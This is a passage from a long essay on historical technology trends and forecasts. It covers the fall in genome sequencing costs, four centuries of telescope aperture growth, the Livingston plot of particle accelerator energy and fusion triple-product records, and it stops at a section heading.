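The programme hit its first target, a genome for $100,000 in five years, almost exactly, but its second target led to a dispute. NHGRI put the cost per genome at $108,065 in July 2009 and $70,333 that October.

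On 14 January 2014, Illumina (2014) announced the "World's First $1,000 Genome". The Scientist's *$1,000 Genome at Last?* breaks the price down into $800 for chemicals, $135 for wear on the machines over four years, and $65 for overheads such as staff. Illumina sold the HiSeq X Ten only as a set of ten machines for $10 million, and BioCentury's *Illumina introduces $1,000 human genome system* (2014) reports that the company expected a set to sequence about 18,000 genomes a year. Dividing $2.5 million of yearly depreciation by 18,000 gives $139, so the $135 is accurate only if the machines run at full capacity. If a laboratory's total overheads stayed the same, each genome would cost about $1,200 at half capacity and $2,800 at a tenth of capacity.

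Critics objected that the price excluded some costs. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) listed electricity, analysis, computing and any mark-up by the laboratory. A diagnostics expert quoted in Dark Daily's *Is Illumina's $1,000 Genome a Reality?* (2014) accepted that a research laboratory might pay $1,000 but said a genome for diagnosing a patient would cost more. Clinics also often need more data. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that comparing a tumour with the same patient's healthy tissue can require more than 90-fold coverage, three times NHGRI's standard.

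NIH had also asked for something harder than what Illumina sold. Its $1,000 target was for assembling a genome from scratch, to at least the quality of the 2002 draft mouse genome. Illumina's machine did re-sequencing, which lays fragments over an existing human sequence and gives less information. NIH wanted that for "well below $1,000". Wetterstrand and LoTempio call the $1,000 genome "really the $1000 alignment". Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality assembly from long fragments at around $20,000 even in recent years, although such an assembly is much better than the mouse draft.

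The X Prize Foundation's competition might have settled the matter with an independent audit. It offered $10 million to a team that sequenced 100 genomes in 30 days, at a cost of $1,000 each and with no more than one error per million bases. According to *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome*, the organisers cancelled the prize in August 2013 because it had been "Outpaced by Innovation". At the time, NHGRI put the cost at about $5,500 per genome.

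The milestone was reached on time, in 2014, if it means the cost of re-sequencing a genome for research on the best machines at full capacity. By NHGRI's accounting, which averages over whatever machines its centres were using, it was reached about five years late, in 2019. The version that NIH specified was further off still. But 2014 and 2019 are both well before 2028, the date that the trend up to 2007 implied.

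### One dominant seller

The plateau after 2011 coincided with a loss of competition. In 2012, the journalist John Markoff described more than three dozen firms racing to sequence a genome for less than $1,000 (*Cost of gene sequencing falls, raising hopes for medical advances*). But Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that Illumina's machines quickly came to dominate production at the NHGRI centres, and that NHGRI stopped collecting figures for the two main rival systems, 454 and SOLiD, at the beginning of 2013. After that, the cost of a genome depended largely on what Illumina charged. Chemicals made up 80% of its $1,000 price, and laboratories that had bought the machines had to keep buying the chemicals.

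The way Illumina sold the HiSeq X Ten suggests that the price was partly a commercial decision. The company limited the machine to human DNA and sold it only in sets of ten. The chemistry didn't require either restriction, but both let Illumina offer a low price to a few very large customers without cutting prices for everyone else.

Market power can explain at most part of the plateau. It started in late 2011, while Illumina's rivals were still in the market, and Illumina itself caused the threefold drop of 2015. A plateau is also expected when a technology matures along an S-curve. NHGRI's figures combine the effects of the technology and the seller's margin, so they can't show how much each contributed to the plateau.

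### Prices up to 2026

New competitors have since pushed advertised prices down. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024, updated 2026) reports that the start-up Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022, launched its machine in early 2024 and later cut the price to $80 per genome. Illumina was claiming $200 per genome by 2024. In February 2026 Ultima launched a larger model that can sequence 60,000 genomes a year, and Element Biosciences introduced a benchtop machine with a price of $100 per genome. Illumina still has roughly 80% of the market.

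The analyst Rob Carlson has kept his own curves for years, using price surveys and industry interviews instead of sequencing centres' accounts. He plots the price per base and productivity, the number of bases one person can process in a day. The latest sequencing points in his update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), are for Ultima's first machine, which sequences more than 30,000 genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run. His productivity curve for DNA synthesis has had no new data since 2008 because nobody has released performance figures for newer machines.

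These prices aren't comparable with NHGRI's $525. NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they count, often without disclosing it, and that a price can be above or below the actual cost. Comparing advertised prices with each other is fairer. From Illumina's $1,000 in 2014 to Ultima's $80 in 2026, the price halved every 3.3 years. If the $80 covers only chemicals, the comparison should start from Illumina's $800 for chemicals, and the halving time is 3.6 years. Both rates are slower than Moore's law. Sequencing has outpaced Moore's law over the whole period since 2001, as people often say, but between July 2015 and May 2022 the cost of a genome fell only 2.6-fold while NHGRI's Moore's law line fell tenfold.

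The $94 genome Quackenbush predicted arrived about ten years late, and only as an advertised price. Front Line Genomics adds that labour, data storage and analysis don't necessarily get cheaper along with sequencing, and doubts that the public will soon be able to buy genomes at these prices.

### The predicted medical uses

The $1,000 genome was pursued for its expected medical benefits. In 2010, an NHGRI announcement carried by Technology Networks said that reaching this price "will enable sequencing to be a part of routine medical care". Francis Collins, who directed the institute until 2008, had given dates for such benefits much earlier. In a 1999 lecture, he imagined a 23-year-old man at a doctor's visit in 2010 learning from genetic tests that his risks of heart disease, colon cancer and lung cancer were several times the average. In 2001, he and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted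 genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010. By 2020, they expected gene-based drugs for diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and cancer treatment matched to each tumour's molecular make-up.

By 2010 companies were selling genetic risk reports on many common diseases, so on a generous reading the first prediction came true. But the reports were weak because, as Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand explain, the variants found by then accounted for only part of the disease in a population. November writes that NHGRI's 2011 plan placed improvements in the effectiveness of healthcare "beyond 2020". He also describes a small 2014 trial at Stanford in which sequencing patients' whole genomes led to little more than confusion and waste, because each person had a huge number of variants that nobody could interpret.

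The predictions for 2020 were most accurate for cancer. Researchers have found nearly 300 genes that drive tumours, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe tumour sequencing as increasingly routine in treatment. Sequencing also became a standard way to diagnose rare single-gene diseases. The predictions were much less accurate for common diseases. The clearest success was a class of cholesterol drugs that block the PCSK9 protein, which reached the market in 2015. But researchers had linked the PCSK9 gene to high cholesterol in 2003 by studying affected families, when sequencing a genome still cost more than $40 million. No comparable wave of gene-based drugs appeared for diabetes or high blood pressure, and new drugs had been getting more expensive to develop for decades.

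Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's account of common diseases explains much of the delay. Dozens or hundreds of variants usually contribute to a common disease, in different combinations in different people, and each has a small effect. Most lie outside the genes, so it's hard to tell which gene they act on. Collins's imagined patient had a few large risks that a doctor could act on, and most real patients don't. Researchers could discover this only by studying very large numbers of people, which they couldn't have done without the fall in cost. Two NIH programmes on common diseases set out to sequence 300,000 whole genomes between them. Sequencing that many would have taken about $2 trillion at the October 2007 cost per genome, and about $160 million at the 2022 cost.

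Sequencing became cheap far sooner than the 2001 trend implied, but the medical advances forecast to follow still came late because researchers did not know enough about what the data meant. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect the next obstacle to be combining the records of millions of patients while respecting what those patients consented to.

The low price also mattered less to some discoveries than one might expect, because scientists found ways to avoid sequencing whole genomes. In the early 2000s, sequencing the genomes of the more than 250 people in the HapMap project, a survey of human genetic variation, could have cost over $2.5 billion. The researchers instead sequenced selected stretches of DNA, then tested more people for the variants they had found. Their catalogue led to chips that now check nearly two million variants for about $50 a person. In 2010, when a whole genome still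 cost more than $20,000, geneticists first identified the cause of an inherited disease by sequencing only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, at about a third of the cost.

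## Four centuries of telescope aperture

The cost of reading a genome fell about 180,000-fold in 21 years. Telescope aperture, the diameter of the main lens or mirror, has taken four centuries to grow about a thousandfold, but it has grown at a much steadier rate.

A wider aperture collects more light, in proportion to its area, so a mirror twice as wide collects four times as much and can show fainter objects. In principle it also shows finer detail. Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, and the smallest angle θ that a telescope can separate is about

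θ = 1.22 · λ/D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the aperture. In green light, a 10 cm telescope can separate two stars 1.3 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Turbulence in the air blurs stars by around an arcsecond anyway, so for most of the telescope's history a wider mirror on the ground brought more light but hardly any more detail.

### A doubling every 50 years

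Racine (2003), in *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture*, compiled the diameters and opening dates of 177 optical telescopes, nine of which were still at the planning stage. Where a telescope had several mirrors, he used the diameter of a single mirror with the same total area. Across the largest telescopes of each period, leaving out those that barely worked, the diameter doubled about every 50 years. He also fitted lines to separate groups:

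| Group | Doubling time (years) | Diameter on the line in 1900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-lens telescopes, 17th century | 25 | (ended earlier) |
| Later lens telescopes, 1730 to 1897 | 45 | 0.9 m |
| All large mirror telescopes up to his time | 50 | 1.6 m |
| "Frontier" mirror telescopes, the largest of their day | 48 | 2.3 m |
| Second-tier mirror telescopes | 47 until about 1950, then falling to 20 by 2000 | 1.0 m |

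Apart from the first group, the doubling time hardly changed as astronomers went from lenses to metal mirrors and then to glass ones. The frontier group gives the most useful line for forecasting:

D(t) = 2.3 · 2^((t − 1900)/48) metres

The formula gives 4.6 m for 1948, when the Hale telescope on Palomar Mountain opened with a 5.1 m mirror. It gives 8.8 m for 1993, when the first of the two Keck telescopes in Hawaii started work with a 10 m mirror. The typical scatter around the line is 14%.

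Some of that neatness comes from hindsight. Racine removed the failures, then drew the line along the upper edge of the telescopes that worked well. One failure was the 1.2 m telescope that William Herschel finished in 1789, a year for which the formula gives 0.46 m. Herschel preferred his older 0.45 m telescope, which produced better images and was much easier to use. Removing the 1.2 m telescope is reasonable, but nobody could have done so in advance. The line therefore describes the largest telescope that works well at a given date, which can be much smaller than the largest one built.

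### The lenses that stopped growing

The earliest telescopes used one simple lens. Glass bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances and blur the image. Astronomers reduced the blur by using lenses with long focal lengths, typically 150 times the lens's diameter.

Racine calculates that if these lenses had kept doubling in diameter every 25 years, astronomers would have had 100 m telescopes by 1900, nine doublings from a 20 cm lens in 1675. But with a focal length 150 times its diameter, a 20 cm lens needs a telescope 30 m long, and a 100 m lens would need one 15 km long. Johannes Hevelius and Giovanni Cassini built telescopes 150 feet (46 m) long, some of which were nearly unusable. Someone plotting apertures in 1680 would have seen decades of fast, regular growth, but the plot would not have shown telescope length, which was the problem.

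John Dollond's achromatic lens of 1758 combined two kinds of glass to focus colours almost together, which allowed much shorter telescopes. Glassmakers struggled to produce large pieces of one of the two kinds, so the largest lenses shrank to about a quarter of their former diameter. At the later rate of growth, lens makers needed about 90 years to regain the old size. The smaller telescopes still surpassed the old ones in image quality and ease of use. Achromatic lenses grew until 1897, when the Yerkes telescope opened with a 1.02 m lens. By then the tubes were again too long to support and drive easily, and nobody could make bigger pieces of glass that were good enough.

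Mirrors don't split colours, and a mirror can rest on a support across its whole back. Astronomers had been building mirror telescopes since Newton built his in 1668, so this alternative was already well developed when lenses reached their limit.

### Plans for 30 m and 100 m

Around 2000, astronomers in the US, Canada and Europe were promoting telescopes far above the frontier line. The largest was OWL, a 100 m design from the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Benn (2002), in *Ground-based optical telescopes*, plotted the total collecting area of the world's telescopes and added, "arbitrarily", a 30 m telescope in 2010 and OWL in 2020. Total area doubled about every eight years on this plot, while the area of the largest single telescope doubles every 24 years on Racine's line. The total can grow faster because astronomers also build more telescopes than they used to. Racine counts eight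 telescopes of about 4 m between 1966 and 1982, and 19 of 6 to 10 m opened or due between 1992 and 2007.

A 100 m mirror has the area of a hundred 10 m mirrors, so the end of Benn's curve depended heavily on one telescope that nobody has built.

Racine compared the historical record with plans for five telescopes of 20 to 100 m, which had tentative opening dates in the following decade or so. Starting from a 12 m aperture in 2005, the plans implied a doubling time of about five years, roughly a tenth of the historical one. He warned that completing them on schedule would be "a dramatic break with 4 centuries of historical evolution". He didn't call it impossible. The Keck telescopes had shown that a computer could keep many small mirror segments aligned as a single surface, and computers were improving much faster than telescopes. But he thought the plans needed dramatic changes in engineering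 and collaboration.

The warning was right about the 2010s. No telescope of 20 m or more opened in that decade, and none has opened since. Benn's 30 m milestone is 16 years overdue. His 100 m milestone is six years overdue, and no project is under way to reach it.

The trend line has roughly held. It gives an aperture of 14 m for 2026. The widest single mirror surface in use, on the Gran Telescopio Canarias in the Canary Islands, measures 10.4 m. The Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona has two 8.4 m mirrors on one mount, which count as about 12 m by Racine's equal-area rule. That is 15% below the line, close to the usual scatter. However, the record has not risen for well over a decade, and the line passed 12 m in 2014.

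### The three giants

Three projects would end that pause. The table sets their latest schedules beside the year in which Racine's line reaches each diameter.

| Telescope | Diameter | Year on Racine's line | Latest schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), Chile | 39 m | 2096 | first light March 2029, science December 2030 |
| Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT), site unsettled | 30 m | 2078 | no firm date |
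| Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT), Chile | 25.4 m | 2066 | science in the 2030s |

The Giant Magellan Telescope would have seven separate 8.4 m mirrors, with the same total area as a single mirror about 22 m across. The trend line reaches that aperture in 2057.

ESO's 39 m ELT is the only one of the three in full construction. According to ESO's *Timeline*, the council approved the programme in June 2012, and the decision to start building came in December 2014. The secondary mirror was ready in 2026, the dome and main structure are due in 2027, and engineers should finish installing the main mirror's 798 segments in 2028. By 2026, more than half of the main mirror had reached Chile (ESO, *More than half of the ELT's giant mirror is now in Chile*, 2026).

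First light, the telescope's first test observation, has been delayed repeatedly. According to European Spaceflight's *Giant Dome Door Fitted to Europe's Extremely Large Telescope*, ESO expected it in 2018 to happen by the end of 2025, then in June 2021 moved the date to September 2027, mainly because of the pandemic. ESO (2025) later announced March 2029, blaming harsh weather, technology that took longer than expected to develop, and equipment that failed during manufacture. The date moved by more than three years in about seven. If delays continued at that pace, first light would come around 2032, though ESO has kept to the 2029 date since.

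The GMT's partners approved construction in 2015, but the project still needs public money to finish. Cooper (2026) reports in *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe* that partners have invested more than $1 billion and that 40% of the components are being fabricated or assembled. The project hopes to complete its final design phase with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) by mid-2027 and start full construction in fiscal year 2028, if NSF and Congress agree.

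The TMT has had trouble with its site and its funding. Its partners chose Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2009, but protesters, many of them Native Hawaiians who hold the mountain sacred, blocked construction. Physics Today's *La Palma picked as alternate site for embattled Thirty Meter Telescope* (2016) reported a plan to start building in April 2018, either in Hawaii or on the Spanish island of La Palma, but construction did not start in either place. In July 2026 Spain offered up to €1 billion in contributions and loans, according to European Spaceflight's *Spain Offers €1 Billion in Bid to Host Thirty Meter Telescope*. IAC (2026), the Canary Islands' astrophysics institute, reported in September that the partners had failed to agree on whether to accept the offer.

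In Hawaii, the TMT still lacks sustained access to the land it leases. University of Hawaiʻi News' *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites* (2026) describes a November policy change favouring construction on old observatory sites, and the university has agreed to reduce the TMT's rent while the project considers moving to one. On 2 December 2026 NSF advanced the TMT to the final design phase, which the GMT had reached a year earlier. The TMT must meet new targets every quarter to stay in that phase, and passing the final review does not guarantee construction.

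### What a 39 m mirror would do to the line

If the 39 m ELT works in 2029, it will be a discontinuity, 67 years ahead of Racine's line. Counting from Herschel's 0.45 m telescope of 1785, it would also shorten the average doubling time for diameter from 48 years to 38. Counting from the Hale telescope of 1948, the doubling time would be 27 or 28 years.

A 39 m telescope opening in 2029 would also change how the forecasts compare. The trend line predicted the 2010s much better than the plans did. But for a telescope of 30 m or more, Benn's date of 2010 would be 19 years too early, and the line's date of 2078 would be 49 years too late. Astronomers who relied only on the line would have correctly doubted the schedules but wrongly expected no such telescope before the 2070s.

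The ELT would be 2.6 times as wide as the trend line gives for its date, the same factor by which Herschel's failed giant exceeded the line. Engineers now have far better reasons to expect success, because segmented mirrors have worked for more than 30 years, but the ELT won't count as a frontier telescope in Racine's sense until astronomers can use it well. Even then, one jump would not establish a faster trend. No observatory has approved anything larger, so the record could stay at 39 m for decades, much as the number of mouse neurons filmed at once stayed flat after light beads microscopy.

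### Money and collaboration

The cost of a ground-based telescope rises much faster than its diameter. In 2004, Gerard van Belle and two colleagues found that cost rose as diameter to the power 2.8 for telescopes built before 1980, and to about 2.5 for later ones with one-piece mirrors. Telescopes with several mirrors or segments, such as Keck, cost less for their size, but there were too few to estimate a separate exponent.

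With a cost exponent of 2.5, doubling the diameter multiplies the cost by 5.7. At Racine's 48-year doubling time, the budget for the largest telescope must rise about 3.7% a year after inflation, a little faster than a typical rich economy grew in the 20th century. The five-year doubling time in the 2003 plans would have required 41% a year. Segmented mirrors could lower these figures, but not by enough to make the plans affordable. Even if cost rose only in proportion to the mirror's area, budgets would have had to grow 32% a year.

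The projects' own cost estimates have also risen. UT Austin (2015) described the GMT as a $1 billion project, and Cooper puts the cost of building and operating it at over $2 billion. The TMT's estimate rose from $1.4 billion in 2016 to $3 billion in 2025, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Science Foundation defunds long stalled controversial Thirty Meter Telescope* (2025). In 2024 NSF's board capped its contribution to the two telescopes at $1.6 billion, which made support for both unlikely (Ambrose, 2024, *NSF likely to drop one of its two planned giant telescopes*).

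Racine separated limits of technology from limits of collaboration. He argued that builders of the world's biggest telescopes always found enough money to reach the size technology allowed, so technology alone set the limit. Individuals managed this in the 1700s, small teams in the 1800s and large institutions in the 1900s. Builders of second-tier telescopes had less money and stayed well below that limit until national and then international partnerships let them catch up after 1950. Racine expected the trend lines for the two groups to cross in about 2010, and left open which limit would then apply. He suspected that collaboration explained why particle accelerators had grown about seven times faster than telescopes, since physics papers had 10 to 20 times as many authors.

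Events since 2010 support the collaboration explanation more than Racine's account of the frontier would suggest. The second-tier line, doubling every 20 years from its crossing point, would have reached nearly 20 m by now. Engineers have known how to make large segmented mirrors since the 1990s, and the GMT's mirrors are a size they have made before. Both American projects have been short of money and have competed for the same funds. The TMT also needed permission to use a particular mountain, which fits neither of Racine's categories. ESO, which had one project funded by a group of governments, started building first, though technical problems caused part of its delay.

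### What aperture leaves out

Aperture has been a poor guide to what telescopes can do, as the shrinking lenses of the 1750s showed. The observer's skill mattered too. Racine quotes the historian Henry King's remark that after Cassini died in 1712, his successors could not even see what he had discovered.

In the 20th century the biggest gains came from parts of the telescope other than the mirror. Photographic plates recorded only about 1% of the light that reached them, while the electronic detectors that began to replace them in the late 1970s record 80% or more. Recording 80 times as much light has the same effect as making the mirror nine times as wide, which would take about 150 years at the growth rate of Racine's line. A 1 m telescope with such a detector records more light than the 5 m Hale telescope did with plates.

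Adaptive optics removes much of the blur caused by the air. A sensor measures the distortion of a star's light, and a computer bends a thin mirror to cancel it. Cooper describes the GMT's version, which has seven flexible mirrors, each 1 m wide and 2 mm thick with about 700 small magnets on its back. Electromagnetic coils push and pull the magnets to reshape the mirror thousands of times a second. With the blur gone, a wider mirror brings finer detail as well as more light, so the time needed to detect a faint star falls with the fourth power of the diameter instead of the square. A 39 m telescope would be about 15 times as fast as a 10 m one if neither had this correction, and about 230 times as fast if both had perfect correction.

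Space telescopes avoid the blurring caused by the atmosphere. The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, has a 2.4 m mirror, slightly smaller than the one that opened on Mount Wilson in 1917. But it can separate details about 0.05 arcseconds apart, far finer than any telescope on the ground could then manage in ordinary use. A plot of aperture would not show this improvement in resolution.

Radio telescopes improved fastest of all. Ekers reports that their sensitivity rose 10^5-fold between 1940 and 2009. Over the same years, diameter on Racine's line rose 2.7-fold, or about sevenfold in area. When huge single dishes reached their limit, radio astronomers moved in the 1980s to arrays of smaller ones. For further growth, Ekers looked to cheap transistor amplifiers that engineers could copy in large numbers and to digital processing of wider bands of radio frequencies, neither of which requires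 a wider dish.

Some major discoveries came from modest instruments. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang with a small horn antenna at Bell Laboratories that had one of the best receivers of its time. In 1967 Antony Hewish and Jocelyn Bell found pulsars, the rapidly spinning remnants of dead stars, with a telescope that a single institute could afford. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found the first planet around a Sun-like star with a 1.9 m telescope in France, when the largest mirrors were five times as wide. Their instrument could measure tiny changes in a star's speed, which mattered more than how much light the telescope collected.

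Ekers cites the astrophysicist Martin Harwit's finding that discoveries in astronomy usually come within five years of the technology that makes them possible, often from observers who built the instrument. But large telescopes have become more important as the field has matured. In 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor needed the giant Arecibo dish to find a pair of orbiting stars whose shrinking orbit gave the first evidence of gravitational waves. Ekers also found that special-purpose instruments accounted for fewer of the key discoveries in radio astronomy over time.

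## Accelerator energy and fusion performance

Telescope builders stayed on their trend line with budgets that needed to grow only a few per cent a year. The trends for particle accelerators and fusion machines were far steeper, and both flattened at about the same time. Record accelerator energy, as physicists usually plot it, doubled every two years from about 1930 to the 1980s. The main measure of fusion performance doubled every 1.7 years from 1969 to 1995, and no machine of the same type has beaten the 1995 record.

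### Beam energy and collision energy

Accelerators push charged particles to high energies and smash them into each other or into a target. Physicists measure the energy in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains crossing one volt, and a TeV is a trillion eV. The Livingston plot shows the record energy by year. Palmer's *High Energy Colliders* puts the growth at 33-fold per decade over six decades, which is tenfold every 6.6 years.

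The cyclotron's successors continued the trend but soon met a limit of their own, which *Collider Experiment* describes. Their magnets held the beam together with a field that weakened slightly towards the outside of the ring, and the tolerances were so tight that physicists in the early 1950s expected a ceiling of about 10 billion eV. In 1952 Ernest Courant, Stanley Livingston and Hartland Snyder, and independently Nicholas Christofilos, found that magnets with alternating gradients hold a beam much more tightly. The cost per unit of energy also fell sharply over the decades that the plot covers.

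Another gain came from making beams collide head-on. When a beam of energy E hits a stationary proton of mass m, most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the energy available to make new particles is only about

E_coll = √(2 · mc² · E)

When two such beams collide head-on, the available energy is 2E. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was designed for 7 TeV per beam, giving 14 TeV collisions (Holzer 2017, *Introduction to Particle Accelerators and their Limitations*). If a proton from one of these beams hit a stationary proton, the available energy would be about 0.11 TeV.

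To plot colliders alongside fixed-target machines, physicists convert a collider's energy into the beam energy that would give the same collisions with a stationary target. For the LHC this is about 100,000 TeV. This equivalent beam energy rises with the square of the collision energy, so it doubles in half the time. When it grows 33-fold per decade, doubling every two years, collision energy grows less than sixfold per decade and doubles every four years.

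AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), part of a wider study of sudden jumps in technology, tested beam energy, collision energy and a measure related to particle speed. It found no jump in any of them larger than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten years of progress on this trend multiplies the plotted energy by 33. The LHC raised the record by a larger factor, but only after a gap of nearly three decades, so it fell below the trend.

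### When the accelerator line bent

In 1986 the Tevatron at Fermilab reached a collision energy of 1.8 TeV. Extended from that point, the Livingston line reaches 13 TeV in 1998. The LHC reached that energy in 2015, 17 years late, and has added less than 1 TeV since. The line is now at about 2,000 TeV, more than 140 times the LHC's energy.

Physicists were slow to give up on the trend. Palmer wrote in the late 1990s that he hoped new kinds of collider would continue it, though "it will not be easy". *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* (2000) added a series of speculative machines after the LHC that would continue the trend. Nobody has built any of them. *The International Linear Collider* (2007) stated that the field had "irrevocably fallen off" the curve.

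The last machine that could have kept to the trend line was the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), an 83 km ring under Texas designed for 40 TeV. The line reaches 40 TeV in about 2004. The US Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after construction had started. According to *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026), CERN's member states approved the LHC 14 months later, after years of resistance from some of them, and it began operating in 2009. CERN cut roughly 800 permanent staff during construction to help pay for it, and the US contributed about half a billion dollars. Canelli, a particle physicist, thinks the two projects differed in the willingness to see them through, not in their physics.

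Money matters so much because of how a proton ring works. The energy of each beam, in TeV, is about

E ≈ 0.3 · B · R

where B is the strength of the bending magnets in tesla and R is the bending radius in kilometres. The LHC has 8.3 tesla magnets and a bending radius of 2.8 km, which gives 7 TeV. To go higher, engineers need stronger magnets or a longer tunnel. Electrons have a harder limit, because they radiate energy when magnets bend their path. For any given ring there is an energy at which they lose as much on each lap as the machine can put back.

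### Plans at CERN and in China

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a ring of 91 km. Its first stage, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons to measure known particles precisely, at energies far below the LHC's. A proton collider with more than twice the SSC's energy could follow in the same tunnel. The longer tunnel would give only about 48 TeV with magnets as strong as the LHC's, so the proton collider would also need magnets about 1.7 times as strong.

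In May 2026 CERN's governing council adopted a strategy that names the FCC-ee as its preferred option. The *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (CERN Council, 2026) describes the strategy as a scientific vision, not a funding decision, and asks CERN's managers to seek pledges so that the council can decide by 2028. A reduced version of the FCC-ee would save about 15% of the construction cost. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) says funding for the project is not settled, though the science is. In October, *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, 2026) reported that difficult negotiations lay ahead over a price of about €16 billion.

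Even if funding comes, the energy record won't rise soon. An upgraded LHC will run from 2030 to 2041, producing more collisions at about the same energy. The FCC-ee could start five to seven years after that run ends, and CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) gives it a 15-year programme. A proton collider therefore could not use the FCC-ee's tunnel before the early 2060s, whereas the Livingston line projected that machine's energy for about 2008.

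China had a similar plan, the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC), with a 100 km ring. Scientific American reported an estimated cost of $5 billion and a hope of building within three years. The project's schedule had construction running from around 2027 to around 2035. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences left the CEPC out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030, according to a project letter reproduced by IHEP (2026), the collider's host institute in Beijing. MIT's *Mature CEPC not in China's newest five-year plan* (2025) quotes the project's leader, Yifang Wang, as planning to submit it again in 2030. If CERN has approved the FCC by then, China will ask to join the FCC and give up the CEPC.

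### The fusion triple product

Fusion researchers heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until they become a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. When two nuclei fuse, they release a neutron, which escapes with four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which can stay and heat the plasma. To produce power, fusion must release energy faster than the plasma loses heat.

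In 1955 the engineer John Lawson worked out what this requires. The usual summary is the triple product n · T · τ, where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat. Researchers give T in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive the value a steady plasma needs:

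n · T · τ = 3T² / [(f + 1/Q) · S · ε/4 − C · √T]

Here f is the fraction of fusion energy that stays in the plasma (one-fifth), S is the rate at which nuclei fuse at temperature T, ε is the energy per reaction, C · √T is the loss through radiation, and Q is the gain, or fusion power divided by heating power.

In an ideal plasma at 14 keV, a gain of 1 requires a triple product of 4.6 × 10^20 keV·s/m³. Ignition, when the plasma needs no outside heating, requires 2.9 × 10^21. Wurzel and Hsu expect a practical power plant with magnetic confinement to need a gain of at least 20, which by their formula requires about 2.3 × 10^21 at 14 keV, roughly four-fifths of the ignition value.

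A tokamak holds the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic fields, partly from a current through the plasma itself. These are some of the values for tokamaks in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*:

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US | 2.4 × 10^19 |
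| 1984 | Alcator C, US | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| 1991 | JET, UK | 6.1 × 10^20 |
| 1995 | TFTR, US | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| 2023 | JET, UK | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10^21 |

The tokamak record for fusion performance rose about 40,000-fold from 1969 to 1995. It doubled every 1.2 years until 1984 and every four years after that, so growth slowed well before it stopped. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) still fitted a single exponential trend, with a doubling time of about 1.7 years, although the record was by then 16 years old.

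The record is less impressive than it looks. TFTR's plasma was at 43 keV, about three times the ideal temperature, and its fusion power was only 16% of the heating power. In 1997 JET reached 63%, the best of any tokamak, with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu warn that higher density can make up for shorter confinement time, and vice versa, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature.

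More recent records have mostly been for how much energy a machine produced or how long the plasma lasted. In 2023, JET released 69 megajoules in one experiment, more than any earlier fusion device other than a weapon, at a gain of 0.37. Its operators wanted long pulses and practice for ITER, and did not try to beat the earlier gain. Stellarators, which shape the field with twisted coils and need no current through the plasma, have improved too. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X reached a triple product of 6.2 × 10^19 in 2017, a thirteenth of TFTR's value, and in 2025 it set a triple-product record for long-lasting plasmas with one that lasted 43 seconds.

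Private companies are much further behind on triple product than their publicity suggests. The best published result from a private machine in the 2025 tables is from Tokamak Energy's ST40, whose triple product was 1/125 of TFTR's. In October 2026, MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* reported that General Fusion had heated a plasma past 1 keV. That is an advance for its method, but the ideal plasma is 14 times as hot.

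### Ignition in 2022

Laser fusion achieved the first gain above 1. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule inside, making the rest implode. A hot spot forms in the centre, and if it ignites, the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it.

On 5 December 2022, NIF produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from about 2 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. By April 2025 the best gain was 4.13, and eight shots had achieved a gain above 1. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so a power plant of this type would need far more efficient lasers and a gain of about 100.

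The triple product did not reflect this progress. A shot in 2017 reached 1.7 × 10^22 and released fusion energy equal to 3% of the laser energy. One in August 2021 reached slightly less, 1.6 × 10^22, but released 69%. The hot spot had warmed from 4.5 to 10.9 keV and started to heat itself. A forecaster who tracked only the triple product would have missed this more than twentyfold rise in gain. After ignition the triple product falls, because burning fuel flies apart sooner, and Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting NIF on that chart after the 2021 shot.

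### The dates people gave

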